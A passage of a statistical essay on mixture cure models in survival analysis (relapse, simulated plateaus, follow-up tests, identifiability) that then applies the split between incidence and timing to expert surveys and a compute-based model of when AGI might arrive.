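The published text gives the probability of relapse by the end of follow-up as 10.9% for the younger group and 14.0% for the older. These figures are almost certainly swapped. The same passage describes a higher risk of relapse in the younger group, and the older group's lower relapse hazard and higher death rate can only reduce the share who relapse. The Kaplan–Meier curves also count deaths as censored, which never makes relapse look rarer, so the older group's figure cannot be above 13.4% unless some relapses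 came after month 120. The table therefore reverses the two figures.

| Estimated probability of relapse | Aged 30 or under | Over 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Cure model | 16.0% | 13.0% |
| Kaplan–Meier at 120 months, deaths censored | 15.3% | 13.4% |
| Competing-risks analysis | 14.0% | 10.9% |

The cure model overstates the probability of relapse by about two percentage points in each group, but the difference between the groups hardly changes. Putter and Andersen conclude that older patients tend to die in remission rather than be cured of relapse. The claim about deaths is well supported, but the relapse hazard, which already excludes patients who have died, is still a little lower in the older group. From the last two rows, about 1.9 points of the 3.1-point difference would remain if nobody died in remission, and the extra deaths account for the other 1.2. This assumes that the patients who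 died would have relapsed at the same rate as those who lived, which nobody can verify.

Neither method gives much evidence that relapse differs by age. The reported standard error for the relapse hazard, 0.116, is also too small. With 154 events, a Cox comparison of two groups has a standard error of at least 2/√154, or 0.16. A standard error of 0.16 gives a 95% interval for the hazard ratio of about 0.59 to 1.12. Two software packages gave different results for the cure model on these data, as two programs had for thin melanoma.

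The word "cured" is more misleading here than the percentages. Of the 1,252 patients with no recorded relapse, 343 had died, and the cure model counts most of those 343 as cured. A patient who hears that 87% of people her age are cured would not guess that the figure includes people who died.

Switching to cumulative incidence does not by itself remove the ambiguity. If patients in two groups relapse at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, but die in remission at a rate of 0.1 in the first group and 0.3 in the second, half of the first group will eventually relapse and a quarter of the second, even though a patient in remission has the same chance of relapsing next month in both groups. Putter and Andersen therefore recommend modelling the competing event as well, so that readers can see what happens to patients who do not relapse.

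### A plateau with nobody cured

Their next example uses simulated data in which every subject eventually has the event, so the true cure fraction is zero. They generated 2,500 event times for each of two groups from the same distribution, with a hazard that rises and falls like a sine wave and comes close to zero at times 2.5, 6.5 and 10.5. When observation ended at random between times 2 and 3, both Kaplan–Meier curves levelled off, and standard tests found evidence of a plateau and of sufficient follow-up. A cure model estimated the cure fractions at 56.0% and 53.9%. When observation of the same subjects ended between times 6 and 7, the tests again found evidence of both, and the estimates fell to 25.3% and 24.8%.

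Each full wave removes just over half of the remaining subjects, so a study ending near time 10.5 should show a third plateau at around 11%.

The cure model at least showed no real difference between two identical groups. Its results would have been more misleading if a treatment had halved the hazard throughout. About 74% of the treated group would then be free of the event at the first lull, compared with 55% of the controls, and about 50% compared with 25% at the second. An analyst would report that the treatment raised the cure rate by 19 percentage points at the first lull or 25 at the second, even though it only delays an event that everyone will eventually have.

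Putter and Andersen admit that the curve looks contrived, but they argue that nothing is known about events after the last censoring time and that real survival curves can also fall in steps. In many cancer trials, doctors look for progression only at scheduled scans, so the curve drops at each scan and stays flat until the next. Late in a trial the scans may be far apart, and the flat stretch can look like a plateau. Methods for interval censoring, such as the one Webb and colleagues used for thin melanoma, can handle this. A true lull in the disease would be much harder to detect.

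### What tests of follow-up can detect

Most tests of sufficient follow-up go back to work by Maller and Zhou in the 1990s. They assess whether the study lasted beyond the latest time at which an uncured subject could have the event. Since nobody observes that time, the tests are based on how long the study continued after the last recorded event.

In a May 2026 tutorial, Mudunkotuwa and colleagues apply one such test to 261 patients in one arm of a leukaemia trial. The event was death, relapse or failure to reach remission. The last event came on day 1,679 and the longest follow-up was 2,659 days, so the final 980 days had no events. There were 19 events in the 980 days before the last one. The test requires more than about 9.4, so the follow-up counts as sufficient. Such a long period without events would be unlikely if they were still occurring at close to the earlier rate.

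They also use RECeUS, a procedure that Selukar and Othus introduced in 2023. It first compares ordinary survival models with cure models. If a cure model fits best, RECeUS checks that the estimated cure fraction is above 2.5%. It also divides the share of uncured subjects still event-free at the end of the study by the same share for all subjects, and this ratio should be below 5%. In the leukaemia arm, the estimated cure fraction is 32.2% and 0.2% of the uncured are still event-free after 7.3 years, so the ratio is 0.6%.

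In *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, Yuen and Musta (2026) find that the older tests declare follow-up sufficient too often. In one of their simulations, the uncured had exponential event times, which have no latest possible value, so follow-up was never sufficient in the strict sense. With 500 subjects, the best of the older tests still declared it sufficient far more often than the nominal 5%. They propose a looser standard, under which follow-up is "practically" sufficient if fewer than 1% of the uncured would have the event after the study ends. Their test for this standard controlled errors better, but every method did poorly when few subjects were uncured and censoring was heavy, as is the case in thin melanoma.

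A test's default conclusion also matters. Yuen and Musta's test assumes that follow-up is too short until the data show otherwise. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) assumes that follow-up is sufficient, so a study can pass just because it has too little data to show that follow-up was too short. Yuen and Musta consider their default safer when the analyst is unsure, because a false claim of sufficient follow-up leads to a wrong cure fraction.

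The tests do not show how much follow-up would be enough, but one can estimate this from a fitted parametric curve. In the leukaemia arm, the fitted Weibull curve for the uncured falls to 1% after about 5.0 years, well within the 7.3 years of follow-up.

These methods offer little protection against the sine-wave hazard. Yuen and Musta assume that events among the uncured become steadily less frequent in the tail. The simulated data violate this assumption only after the first lull, when a short study has ended. The same data would probably pass RECeUS, because a Weibull cure model can follow the curve closely up to the lull and would imply that almost no uncured subjects remain at the end. Using that fitted curve to estimate the required follow-up would lead to the same mistake.

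For this reason Mudunkotuwa and colleagues put clinical judgment before graphs and tests, and say that analysts should ask specialists whether cure is plausible and how late failures can occur. They note that doctors usually regard adults with acute myeloid leukaemia as cured if they survive five years. This information comes from outside the trial, and the sine-wave simulation has no equivalent. Applied papers sometimes rely on much less. *Identification of Risk Factors for Relapse in Childhood Leukemia* requires long follow-up and a significant cure rate, but it also recommends cure models when the survival curve is flat at the end of the study, a condition the sine-wave data meet twice.

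In one of the tutorial's examples, support for a cure model depended on when the data were cut off. The example is a transplant study of 48 patients with up to 1.6 years of follow-up, and the full data showed little visual evidence of a cure fraction. When Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cut the data off at one year, both the graph and the tests supported a cure model. They suspect that reporting changed after the first year, when active monitoring ended. That may be right, but evidence for cure is weak if it gets stronger when the latest data are removed. They also cite a comparison of six cancer trials, each analysed at an earlier and a later date, in which early cure-model estimates of mean survival could be meaningfully higher or lower than later ones.

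### Two descriptions of the same curve

The last example in *No cure for cure models* concerns the direction of an incidence effect. It has two groups, coded 0 and 1. In group 0, half of the subjects are cured and the rest have the event at a constant rate of 1, so the survival curve is

S₀(t) = 1/2 + 1/2·exp(−t).

In the first description of group 1, two-thirds are cured and the uncured have twice the hazard of the uncured in group 0:

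S₁(t) = 2/3 + 1/3·exp(−2t).

The odds of cure are 1 in group 0 and 2 in group 1, so the odds ratio is 2.

In the second description, only one-third of group 1 are cured, and the hazard of the uncured is 2/(1 + exp(2t)). This starts at 1, the same as in group 0, and falls towards zero. The odds of cure are now 1/2, and so is the odds ratio. To find the survival curve of the uncured, we add up the hazard from 0 to t, which gives ln 2 − ln(1 + exp(−2t)). The curve is the exponential of minus this sum:

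S_u(t) = (1 + exp(−2t))/2.

Putting this into the mixture formula gives

S₁(t) = 1/3 + 2/3·(1 + exp(−2t))/2 = 2/3 + 1/3·exp(−2t).

This is exactly the same curve as before, so no amount of data on event times could distinguish the two descriptions. Group 1 seems to have either twice or half the odds of cure, depending on whether we assume proportional hazards among the uncured.

But the second description uses "uncured" in an unusual sense. Its S_u(t) levels off at 1/2 as t grows, so half of the uncured never have the event. The share of group 1 who never have it is therefore 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, as in the first description. If cure means never having the event, the odds ratio is 2 in both descriptions. Putter and Andersen note in their discussion that the cure probability in such a model is π + (1 − π) times the limit of S_u, but they do not apply this correction to the example.

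The mixture cure model normally excludes the second description. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues, for instance, require the uncured group's survival curve to fall to zero. The example therefore shows that "uncured" has no fixed meaning without this requirement. It does not show that a cure model can reverse a covariate's effect on whether the event ever occurs.

The same problem affects the simulation that Putter and Andersen built on this example. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 subjects for each of six values of a parameter λ. One-third of group 1 were labelled cured, and the others had the hazard 2/(1 + exp(2t))^λ. The average log odds ratio from the standard cure model rose with λ, from −log 2 when λ was 0 to +log 2 when λ was 1. They present the rise as bias caused by wrongly assuming proportional hazards.

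For every λ above zero, however, the hazard falls so fast that its total over all time is finite, so some of the "uncured" never have the event. Integrating the hazard numerically gives the actual shares.

| λ | Labelled cured in group 1 | Never have the event in group 1 | Odds ratio for never having the event, group 1 over group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 34% | 0.51 |
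| 0.4 | 33% | 40% | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 33% | 50% | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 59% | 1.43 |
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 2.00 |

At both ends of the table, the average estimate equals the true odds ratio for never having the event. In between, it moves in the right direction but may be somewhat biased, because the hazards among subjects who have the event are not exactly proportional. The estimate at λ = 1 is correct for whether the event occurs, which is what incidence is supposed to describe, even though it looked reversed.

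The reversal would be real if the study ended at time 5, when the curve for group 1 is flat at 2/3, and half of the remaining subjects in that group had the event at time 8. The group's true cure fraction would then be 1/3 and the true odds ratio 1/2, but the odds ratio estimated from the data up to time 5 would still be 2. A better timing model could not correct this error because, as with the sine-wave hazard, it comes from ending follow-up too early.

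Musta and colleagues report that a wrong model of event timing (the latency model) can still bias the incidence coefficients, especially in small samples. Their two-step method first estimates each subject's cure probability from the plateau among subjects with similar covariates, then fits the logistic curve to those probabilities. This method relies less on the latency model and gave more stable results in their simulations. With only two groups, an analyst can skip the latency model and compare the plateaus directly, which in the example gives 1/2 and 2/3. With many covariates and few events, there is no visible plateau for each combination of covariates, so the estimates depend much more on the assumed latency model.

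### The conditions for identifying incidence

A model is identifiable if different parameter values would produce different data. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues distinguish two versions of this. The first requires that a survival curve known for all time split into a cure fraction and an uncured curve in only one way. The usual Weibull and log-normal cure models satisfy it, and so does the logistic–Cox model if the covariates vary suitably. The second requires that the data actually collected be enough to determine the split, which depends on follow-up.

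Musta and colleagues list four formal conditions for the logistic–Cox model. Every subject's probability of the event must be strictly between 0 and 1. There must be a finite time by which all uncured subjects have had the event. At almost every combination of covariates, subjects must have some chance of being observed beyond that time. The covariates must vary, and none may be an exact combination of the others.

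The general proofs require sufficient follow-up at every covariate value, which a long plateau in the pooled data does not guarantee. If older patients leave a study early, the plateau may come mostly from younger ones and provide little information about the older group's incidence. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues mention work suggesting that sufficient follow-up in one of two trial arms may be enough.

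Putter and Andersen object to the finite end point itself. For all the uncured to have had the event by a fixed date, their hazard must become infinite as that date approaches, and hardly any of the usual distributions behave like this. Sy and Taylor's zero-tail constraint assumes such an end point and imposes it on the fitted curve. Yuen and Musta agree that a strict end point is rarely realistic in medicine, so they allow a negligible number of late events. This seems reasonable if there is outside evidence that late events are rare.

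### Cure from one event or from all

Some cure models already include competing events. Sanyal reviews 26 of them and finds that 18 define cure as immunity to every event in the model, while eight define it as immunity to one event, so the other events can still occur.

Assuming that some patients are immune to every event makes little sense when death is one of the events. Sanyal fitted a model with this assumption to 137 leukaemia patients after bone marrow transplants, of whom 42 relapsed and 41 died without relapsing. The fitted curves imply that 25% of patients with high-risk acute myeloid leukaemia and 43% of the others would never relapse or die. Sanyal warns against treating these as clinical cure estimates, since half of the patients were observed for less than 1.28 years. The model is still useful for separating relapse from death. The estimated chance of avoiding relapse was 42%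 in the high-risk group and 72% in the other group, while the estimates for death before relapse were nearly identical. The difference between the groups therefore comes from relapse, the reverse of the pattern for age in the larger transplant study.

In *Vertical modeling* (2015), Nicolaie, Taylor and Legrand first model whether and when a patient has any event, and then which type it is, given when it happens. This avoids assigning each patient a future cause of failure at the start. The method still assumes that some patients never have any of the events, so it would not suit a study of relapse and death either.

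Models in which cured patients are immune only to relapse match the biology better, because a patient whose leukaemia is gone can still die of an infection. Putter and Andersen accept that a model of this kind by Beesley and Taylor answers part of their criticism. They still prefer a standard competing-risks analysis, because it doesn't assume a hidden group of cured patients who will never relapse. That assumption also makes it difficult to classify patients who die early in remission, since some of them would have relapsed later. Basu and Tiwari's version, which Sanyal describes, either lets cured and uncured patients die of other causes at different rates or requires the rates to be equal. It is hard to tell from the data which is right, because nobody knows who was cured.

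When death from any cause is the event, Putter and Andersen suggest using statistical cure, which patients reach when their death rate is no higher than the general population's. *Treatment of Follicular Lymphoma With CHOP and Anti-CD20 Therapy*, a report on 15 years of follow-up in a lymphoma trial, uses such a cure model, with cured patients dying at the background rate for the US population. But cancer patients may have a higher risk of dying from other causes, for example because of their treatment, and the model would then count some of those deaths as failures to cure. *A new cure model that corrects for increased risk of non-cancer death* adds this extra risk to the calculation.

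The competing-risks analysis that Putter and Andersen recommend gives age a single hazard ratio for relapse, so it could miss opposing effects on whether and when patients relapse, as the Cox model did in tonsil cancer. Cumulative incidence curves for each age group would show such a pattern up to the end of follow-up without assuming that anyone is cured, but they cannot show whether more patients will relapse after that.

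## An expert survey that asks whether and when AGI will arrive

In the medical and demographic studies, investigators counted how many of the people studied had the event. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, will arrive once or not at all, so its incidence cannot be a share of a population. If a forecaster puts the chance of AGI at 80%, that is her degree of belief that it will arrive, and her 20% belief that it won't is the counterpart of the cure fraction. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) makes a similar point about researchers' estimates of AI risk, which are expert judgments about something unprecedented rather than probabilities calculated from measured frequencies.

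The covariates also differ from those in the tonsil data, which were features of patients, such as age and radiation dose. With a single event, only the forecasters and their assumptions can vary, so a covariate effect is a difference between two forecasters, or between one forecaster's answers under two assumptions. Because there are no event times to fit and no plateau to inspect, the only way to separate incidence from latency is to ask forecasters for both. The outcome will hardly test their answers, since an arrival in 2045 would be compatible with a forecast of either 80% or 40%.

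The mixture model's arithmetic still applies, because degrees of belief should follow the same rules as other probabilities. The chance that AGI arrives by a given year is the incidence times the chance that it arrives by then if it arrives at all.

### From conditional to unconditional dates

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers they gave between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then said when they would expect that agreement if it happens.

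The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives unconditional probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%. Superforecasters also gave an 80% probability of agreement before 2100, but their median date, assuming agreement, was slightly earlier, at 2047.

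| Year | Chance by then, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Chance by then, all outcomes counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the date at which the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. This is halfway between 50% and 75%, so linear interpolation puts the median at about 2057, halfway between 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters' unconditional probability is 40% by 2047, so their unconditional median must be later.

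The heading above these results in the Institute's post mentions "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" but omits the condition, which is stated in the text below. Someone who read only the heading would think the experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, when their answers imply a 40% chance.

The condition matters less for early dates. When all outcomes count, the year by which the chance reaches 25% moves from 2039 to about 2042, while the year for 75% moves from 2065 to about 2091. The 2091 figure is crude because it assumes that the chance rises in a straight line from 2065 to 2100. The size of the shift also depends on the incidence. With the same conditional dates, the unconditional median would be 2053 if the chance of agreement before 2100 were 90%, and 2063 if it were 70%. If the chance were below 50%, there would be no unconditional median before 2100, as in group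 B of the opening example.

A forecaster's probability that AGI will arrive before 2100 should also fall as time passes without it, just as the weight that Sy and Taylor's algorithm gives to a censored patient falls with longer follow-up. Suppose 2050 passes without agreement and a forecaster with the median answers has learned nothing else. She should now give a probability of 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4), or 67%, that agreement will come before 2100. If 2065 passes too, the probability falls to 50%. If she still says 80% in 2065, she must have changed her mind about the timing or the incidence for some other reason.

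### What the panel's medians leave open

The median probability and the median dates may come from different people. Suppose three experts give chances of 20%, 80% and 100% that the panel will agree before 2100, and chances of 90%, 10% and 50% that, if it does, it will do so by 2050. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 50%, suggests an unconditional probability of 40% by 2050. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 18%, 8% and 50%, with a median of 18%.

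The conversion would be exact if experts who gave higher probabilities always gave earlier dates too. This seems more plausible than the invented example, since someone who thinks AGI is close probably has few doubts that it will arrive. The Institute could settle this by multiplying each panelist's own answers before taking the median. Medians also don't show how much people disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analyzed earlier questions to the same panel and found that roughly half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and roughly half from uncertainty within each expert's forecast.

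The remaining 20% includes both "never" and arrival after 2100. If half of it were for arrival after 2100, the incidence over all time would be 90%, and the median date conditional on AGI ever arriving would be about 2054 instead of 2050. The unconditional median would still be 2057. Unconditional figures for dates before 2100 do not depend on how the last 20% is split, so they are easier to compare between surveys.

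The event is also an agreement among panelists, which could come years after a system first meets the criteria. Experts may not recognise AGI at the same time. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers using a looser definition, which requires at least the ability of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of them said AGI already existed. A footnote in the Institute's own post gives a second definition, which requires a system to beat the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best human performance is harder than reaching the 90th percentile, but covering "the vast majority" of tasks is easier than covering every occupation, and the footnote sets no limit on cost.

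Readers can easily mistake a forecast about the panel for a forecast about AI. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how this happened with an earlier question. Panelists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose a "rapid" scenario in 2030, but the Institute's report presented the result as a probability of rapid progress. For the AGI question, panelists do give a probability, so the conversion above is legitimate, but the result is the probability that a majority of the panel will agree.

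### Fitting a curve that has to reach 100%

Most surveys of AI researchers have asked only for dates, or for probabilities by certain dates. The best-known series comes from the research organisation AI Impacts, which has run four rounds since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question concerned when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of those who answered it gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Neither version included a separate probability that it would never happen.

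Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers and then averaged the fitted curves. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, used the same method. The cumulative probability of a gamma distribution always rises to 100% eventually, and so does the average of several such curves. The method therefore gives every respondent an incidence of 1, regardless of what they believe, and treats any doubt about whether the event will happen as a belief that it will happen late.

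Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years, and Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100 million years. Suppose a respondent answers 10 years for 10%, 40 years for 50% and "never" for 90%, meaning she thinks the probability will always stay below 90%. Any gamma curve that comes close to her first two answers is practically at 100% after 100 million years, so the fitted curve passes through those two and misses the third. It reaches 90% after about 105 years and 99% after about 190. Replacing "never" with a billion years would make no difference, and Grace and colleagues likewise found that their results were insensitive to the number chosen.

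Fitting a curve can remove doubt from real answers in the same way. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that a gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it cannot match every set of three answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve raised this to 99.98%. Adamczewski refitted the data with more flexible curves that pass through all three answers, but the combined forecast hardly changed. These curves are still distributions over dates, so they cannot represent a belief that AGI will never arrive, however closely they fit the answers.

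Few people wrote "never". On the question about all tasks, the average answer for the 90% date was 457,000 years, as one would expect if about 0.5% of respondents had answered "never" and the rest had given ordinary numbers. The average for a similar question about all occupations was about a million years, which would mean about 1%. Each percentage is only about four people. But many more people could have doubts, because respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years had no way to write "never". At least 15% of them gave a zero chance that all occupations would be automatable within 50 years, which could mean that it will never happen or that it will happen in 60 years.

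Many of those respondents pull the average curve far into the future. In Adamczewski's recalculation with the original method, the combined forecast for all occupations reaches 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843. In a clinical trial, a curve that took 733 years to rise 30 points would look almost like a plateau. Adamczewski also found that the fitted probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form one cluster near zero and another near 100%. Some researchers in the low cluster may expect full automation in the 23rd century, while others may think it impossible. The fitted curves show both groups as expecting it eventually.

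### Assumptions built into the question

Grace and colleagues obtained a 50% date of 2047 for all tasks but 2116 for all occupations, although an occupation seems to be a collection of tasks. They do not know why the answers differ so much. One difference in the wording is directly relevant to incidence, because only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption".

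A war or catastrophe that ended AI research would be a competing event, like death in remission for a leukaemia patient, and the instruction excludes it. So the 2047 date is also conditional, but on the absence of such a disruption rather than on the event itself happening. Respondents could still doubt that machines would ever be able to do every task. In the 2026 panel's question, by contrast, a catastrophe that prevented AGI would count towards the remaining 20%.

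The form of the question also affects the forecasts. For all tasks, respondents who gave years put the 50% date 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Perhaps asking for the year in which the probability reaches 90% encourages people to take arrival for granted, so that they give conditional dates without realising it. This can't be the whole explanation, because respondents who gave probabilities also forecast much later dates for the automation of retail sales jobs, even though they evidently had little doubt that it would happen. More than a quarter of them were certain that it would be feasible within 50 years, and the median answer was 90%.

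Portfolio reports 50% dates of 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, based on 1,580 respondents in the latest round. AI Impacts conducted that round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. In 2016, the date for tasks was 2061. The change could reflect faster expected progress, but an unconditional median also moves earlier when respondents become more confident that the event will happen at all, even if their expected timing stays the same.

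Who takes part in the survey can affect the answers about both whether and when AGI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field. People who think AGI is impossible may be less likely to enter the field or to answer a survey about it.

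Other summaries have the same limitation. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares company leaders, AI researchers and three groups of forecasters by the year in which each gives a 25% chance of AGI, with no column for whether it will arrive. The distinction between whether and when has less effect at such an early quantile. Respondents to the Cybernews poll could choose a range of dates or answer that AGI cannot be achieved, and 3.9% chose the latter. This figure is a share of people, so it can miss partial doubt. A researcher who thought there was a 30% chance that AGI would never arrive would probably have chosen a date range.

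### Splitting a disagreement from 2022

Four years earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had collected forecasts that make it possible to partly separate whether AGI will arrive from when, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various fields made forecasts about catastrophic risks, discussed them in teams and competed for rewards for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. Among other things, they estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, would affirm by a certain year that AGI exists. The table gives the median answers that Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* and adds the first figure divided by the second.

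| Group | By 2050 | By 2100 | By 2050, if by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 20.5% | 74.8% | 27% |
| All experts | 45.5% | 85.0% | 54% |

The groups were 25 percentage points apart on 2050. The averaging rule that Linero and colleagues used for breast cancer chemotherapy can split this gap as well. The difference in the 2100 probabilities, multiplied by the average conditional share, gives

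(0.850 − 0.748) × (0.535 + 0.274)/2 = 0.041.

The difference in timing, multiplied by the average 2100 probability, gives

(0.535 − 0.274) × (0.850 + 0.748)/2 = 0.209.

About 4 of the 25 points come from the probability of AGI by 2100, and about 21 come from timing before 2100. If we use one group's timing instead of the average, the contribution from the probability of AGI by 2100 is between 3 and 5.5 points. The superforecasters were mainly more doubtful that AGI would come in the first half of the period, and only slightly more doubtful that it would come this century.

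As with the 2026 panel, 2100 is an arbitrary end point, but the choice matters little because timing accounts for more of the difference than incidence whatever the two groups expect after 2100. If the experts were certain that AGI would come eventually and the superforecasters gave it no chance after 2100, timing would account for 16 points and incidence for 9. If those beliefs were swapped, timing would account for 31 points and incidence for −6.

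The medians are less reliable. Of the tournament's 169 participants, only 27 to 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered this question, depending on the year. Only five of the experts specialised in AI. They gave 46% for 2050 and 87% for 2100, very close to the figures for the whole expert group, but their forecasts had moved much further apart by the end of the tournament.

By 2026 the two groups differed much less. The superforecasters' answers imply a probability of more than 40% by 2050, about twice the 20.5% from 2022, while their probability for 2100 had risen by only five points. This suggests that they changed their minds mostly about timing. However, the 2022 and 2026 figures come from different panels and refer to different events, one decided by Bostrom's judgment and the other by a majority of the panel.

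In a separate tournament question, forecasters estimated only the date of an "advanced AI" system that could pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test. Superforecasters gave a median of 2060 and a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. A forecaster who gives a 95th percentile of 2120 must either be at least 95% confident that the system will exist by then or be assuming that it will arrive at some point. Hadshar notes that this appears to be a lower bar than Bostrom's AGI, so the greater confidence may be real, but we can't tell from the dates alone whether forecasters simply assumed the system would arrive.

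The tournament's follow-up survey gives more reason for caution. It did not reward accuracy, and it defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the economy as profoundly. The superforecasters' median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%. Those who had also answered the question about Bostrom had given about 21% by 2050, a deadline twenty years earlier. A different definition and a larger group of respondents could explain much of this, but the drop of at least 8 points is about twice the 4 points that the split attributes to incidence.

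## Doubts about feasibility and doubts about compute growth in one model

Survey answers give dates and probabilities but not the reasons behind them. One forecaster may doubt that AGI will arrive because she thinks no amount of computing power would produce it. Another may think that enough computing power would produce it, but expect the supply to grow more slowly than it has so far. The first doubt seems to be about whether AGI arrives and the second about when, but in a simple model that contains both, this holds only if the supply of computing power doesn't stop growing too early.

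### A requirement and a growing supply

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. That number is the training compute, or compute for short. Suppose AGI arrives as soon as the available compute, C(t), reaches an unknown requirement, R. Then

P(AGI by time t) = P(R ≤ C(t)).

Both are easiest to measure in orders of magnitude above today's level, where one order is a factor of ten. The numbers that follow are illustrative. In the baseline case, a forecaster gives an 80% probability that R lies between 0 and 10 orders above today's level, with every value in that range equally likely, and a 20% probability that no amount of compute suffices. Compute grows by 0.5 orders a year, or a little more than threefold. After ten years it has covered half the range, so the probability that AGI has arrived is 0.8 × 5/10, or 40%. This probability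 reaches 80% after 20 years and stays there.

Each of the other three cases changes one assumption. In the first, compute growth falls to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year. In the second, the probability that no amount of compute suffices rises to 60%. In the third, compute stops growing once it is 5 orders of magnitude above today's level.

| Case | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Ever | Conditional median | Unconditional median |
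|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 80% | 80% | 10 years | 12.5 years |
| Halved growth | 20% | 40% | 80% | 20 years | 25 years |
| Feasibility doubt | 20% | 40% | 40% | 10 years | None |
| Ceiling at 5 orders | 40% | 40% | 40% | 5 years | None |

Halving compute growth doubles the time needed to reach any compute requirement but leaves the eventual probability at 80%, so it affects only latency. The feasibility doubt halves the probability at every date but leaves the conditional median at ten years, so it affects only incidence. Yet the two forecasts are identical for the first 20 years, when both rise by two percentage points a year. A survey covering only those years could not distinguish the two forecasters, just as a short clinical trial cannot distinguish delayed relapses from prevented ones.

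Compute growth can be measured as it happens. After five years, compute will be about 320 times today's level in the baseline case, but only 18 times if growth is halved. Feasibility is much harder to learn about. If five years pass in the baseline case without AGI, the probability that no amount of compute would be enough for AGI rises only from 20% to 25%.

The ceiling case follows the baseline for ten years and then stays at 40%, so a doubt about compute growth becomes a doubt about whether AGI arrives at all. The conditional median, which is the median arrival time if AGI does arrive, also falls from ten years to five. AGI doesn't arrive sooner under any requirement, but the ceiling rules out the late arrivals, those with requirements between 5 and 10 orders of magnitude. The hypothetical cancer drug that cured only slow relapsers shortened the average time to relapse in the same way.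 Someone who compared only conditional dates would mistake the forecaster who expects a ceiling for the more optimistic one.

In general, let q be the probability that some finite amount of compute suffices, F the distribution of R if so, and K the highest level that compute ever reaches. Then

incidence = q·F(K)

share of eventual arrivals by time t = F(C(t)) / F(K).

K appears in both formulas. Growth affects latency alone only if K is above every plausible requirement, so that F(K) is 1.

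Doubts about current methods can also be about timing. If the forecaster thinks the methods are inefficient, she might keep her 80% but spread it over 0 to 20 orders of magnitude. Her forecast at every date would then be the same as if compute growth were halved. With a ceiling at 5 orders of magnitude, however, the wider range would also cut the incidence from 40% to 20%.

### A slowdown or a ceiling?

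Compute can keep growing forever and still never pass a ceiling. Suppose it grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude in the first year, and each year's growth is 10% smaller than the last. The total is 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), which never exceeds 5 orders. If compute instead grows by 5/10 of an order in the first year, 5/11 in the second, 5/12 in the third and so on, the total has no ceiling and passes 10 orders after about 61 years.

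With the baseline beliefs about R, the two paths give similar forecasts after ten years, 26% and 29%. But the first forecast can never exceed 40%, while the second eventually reaches 80%. A decade of slowing growth would therefore be poor evidence of whether compute has a ceiling.

A forecaster who is unsure which case holds can combine them. If she gives a 50% chance to a ceiling at 5 orders of magnitude and 50% to continued baseline growth, her incidence is 60% and her conditional median is 7.5 years.

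### How fast compute is growing

Training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year (0.40 orders of magnitude) since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

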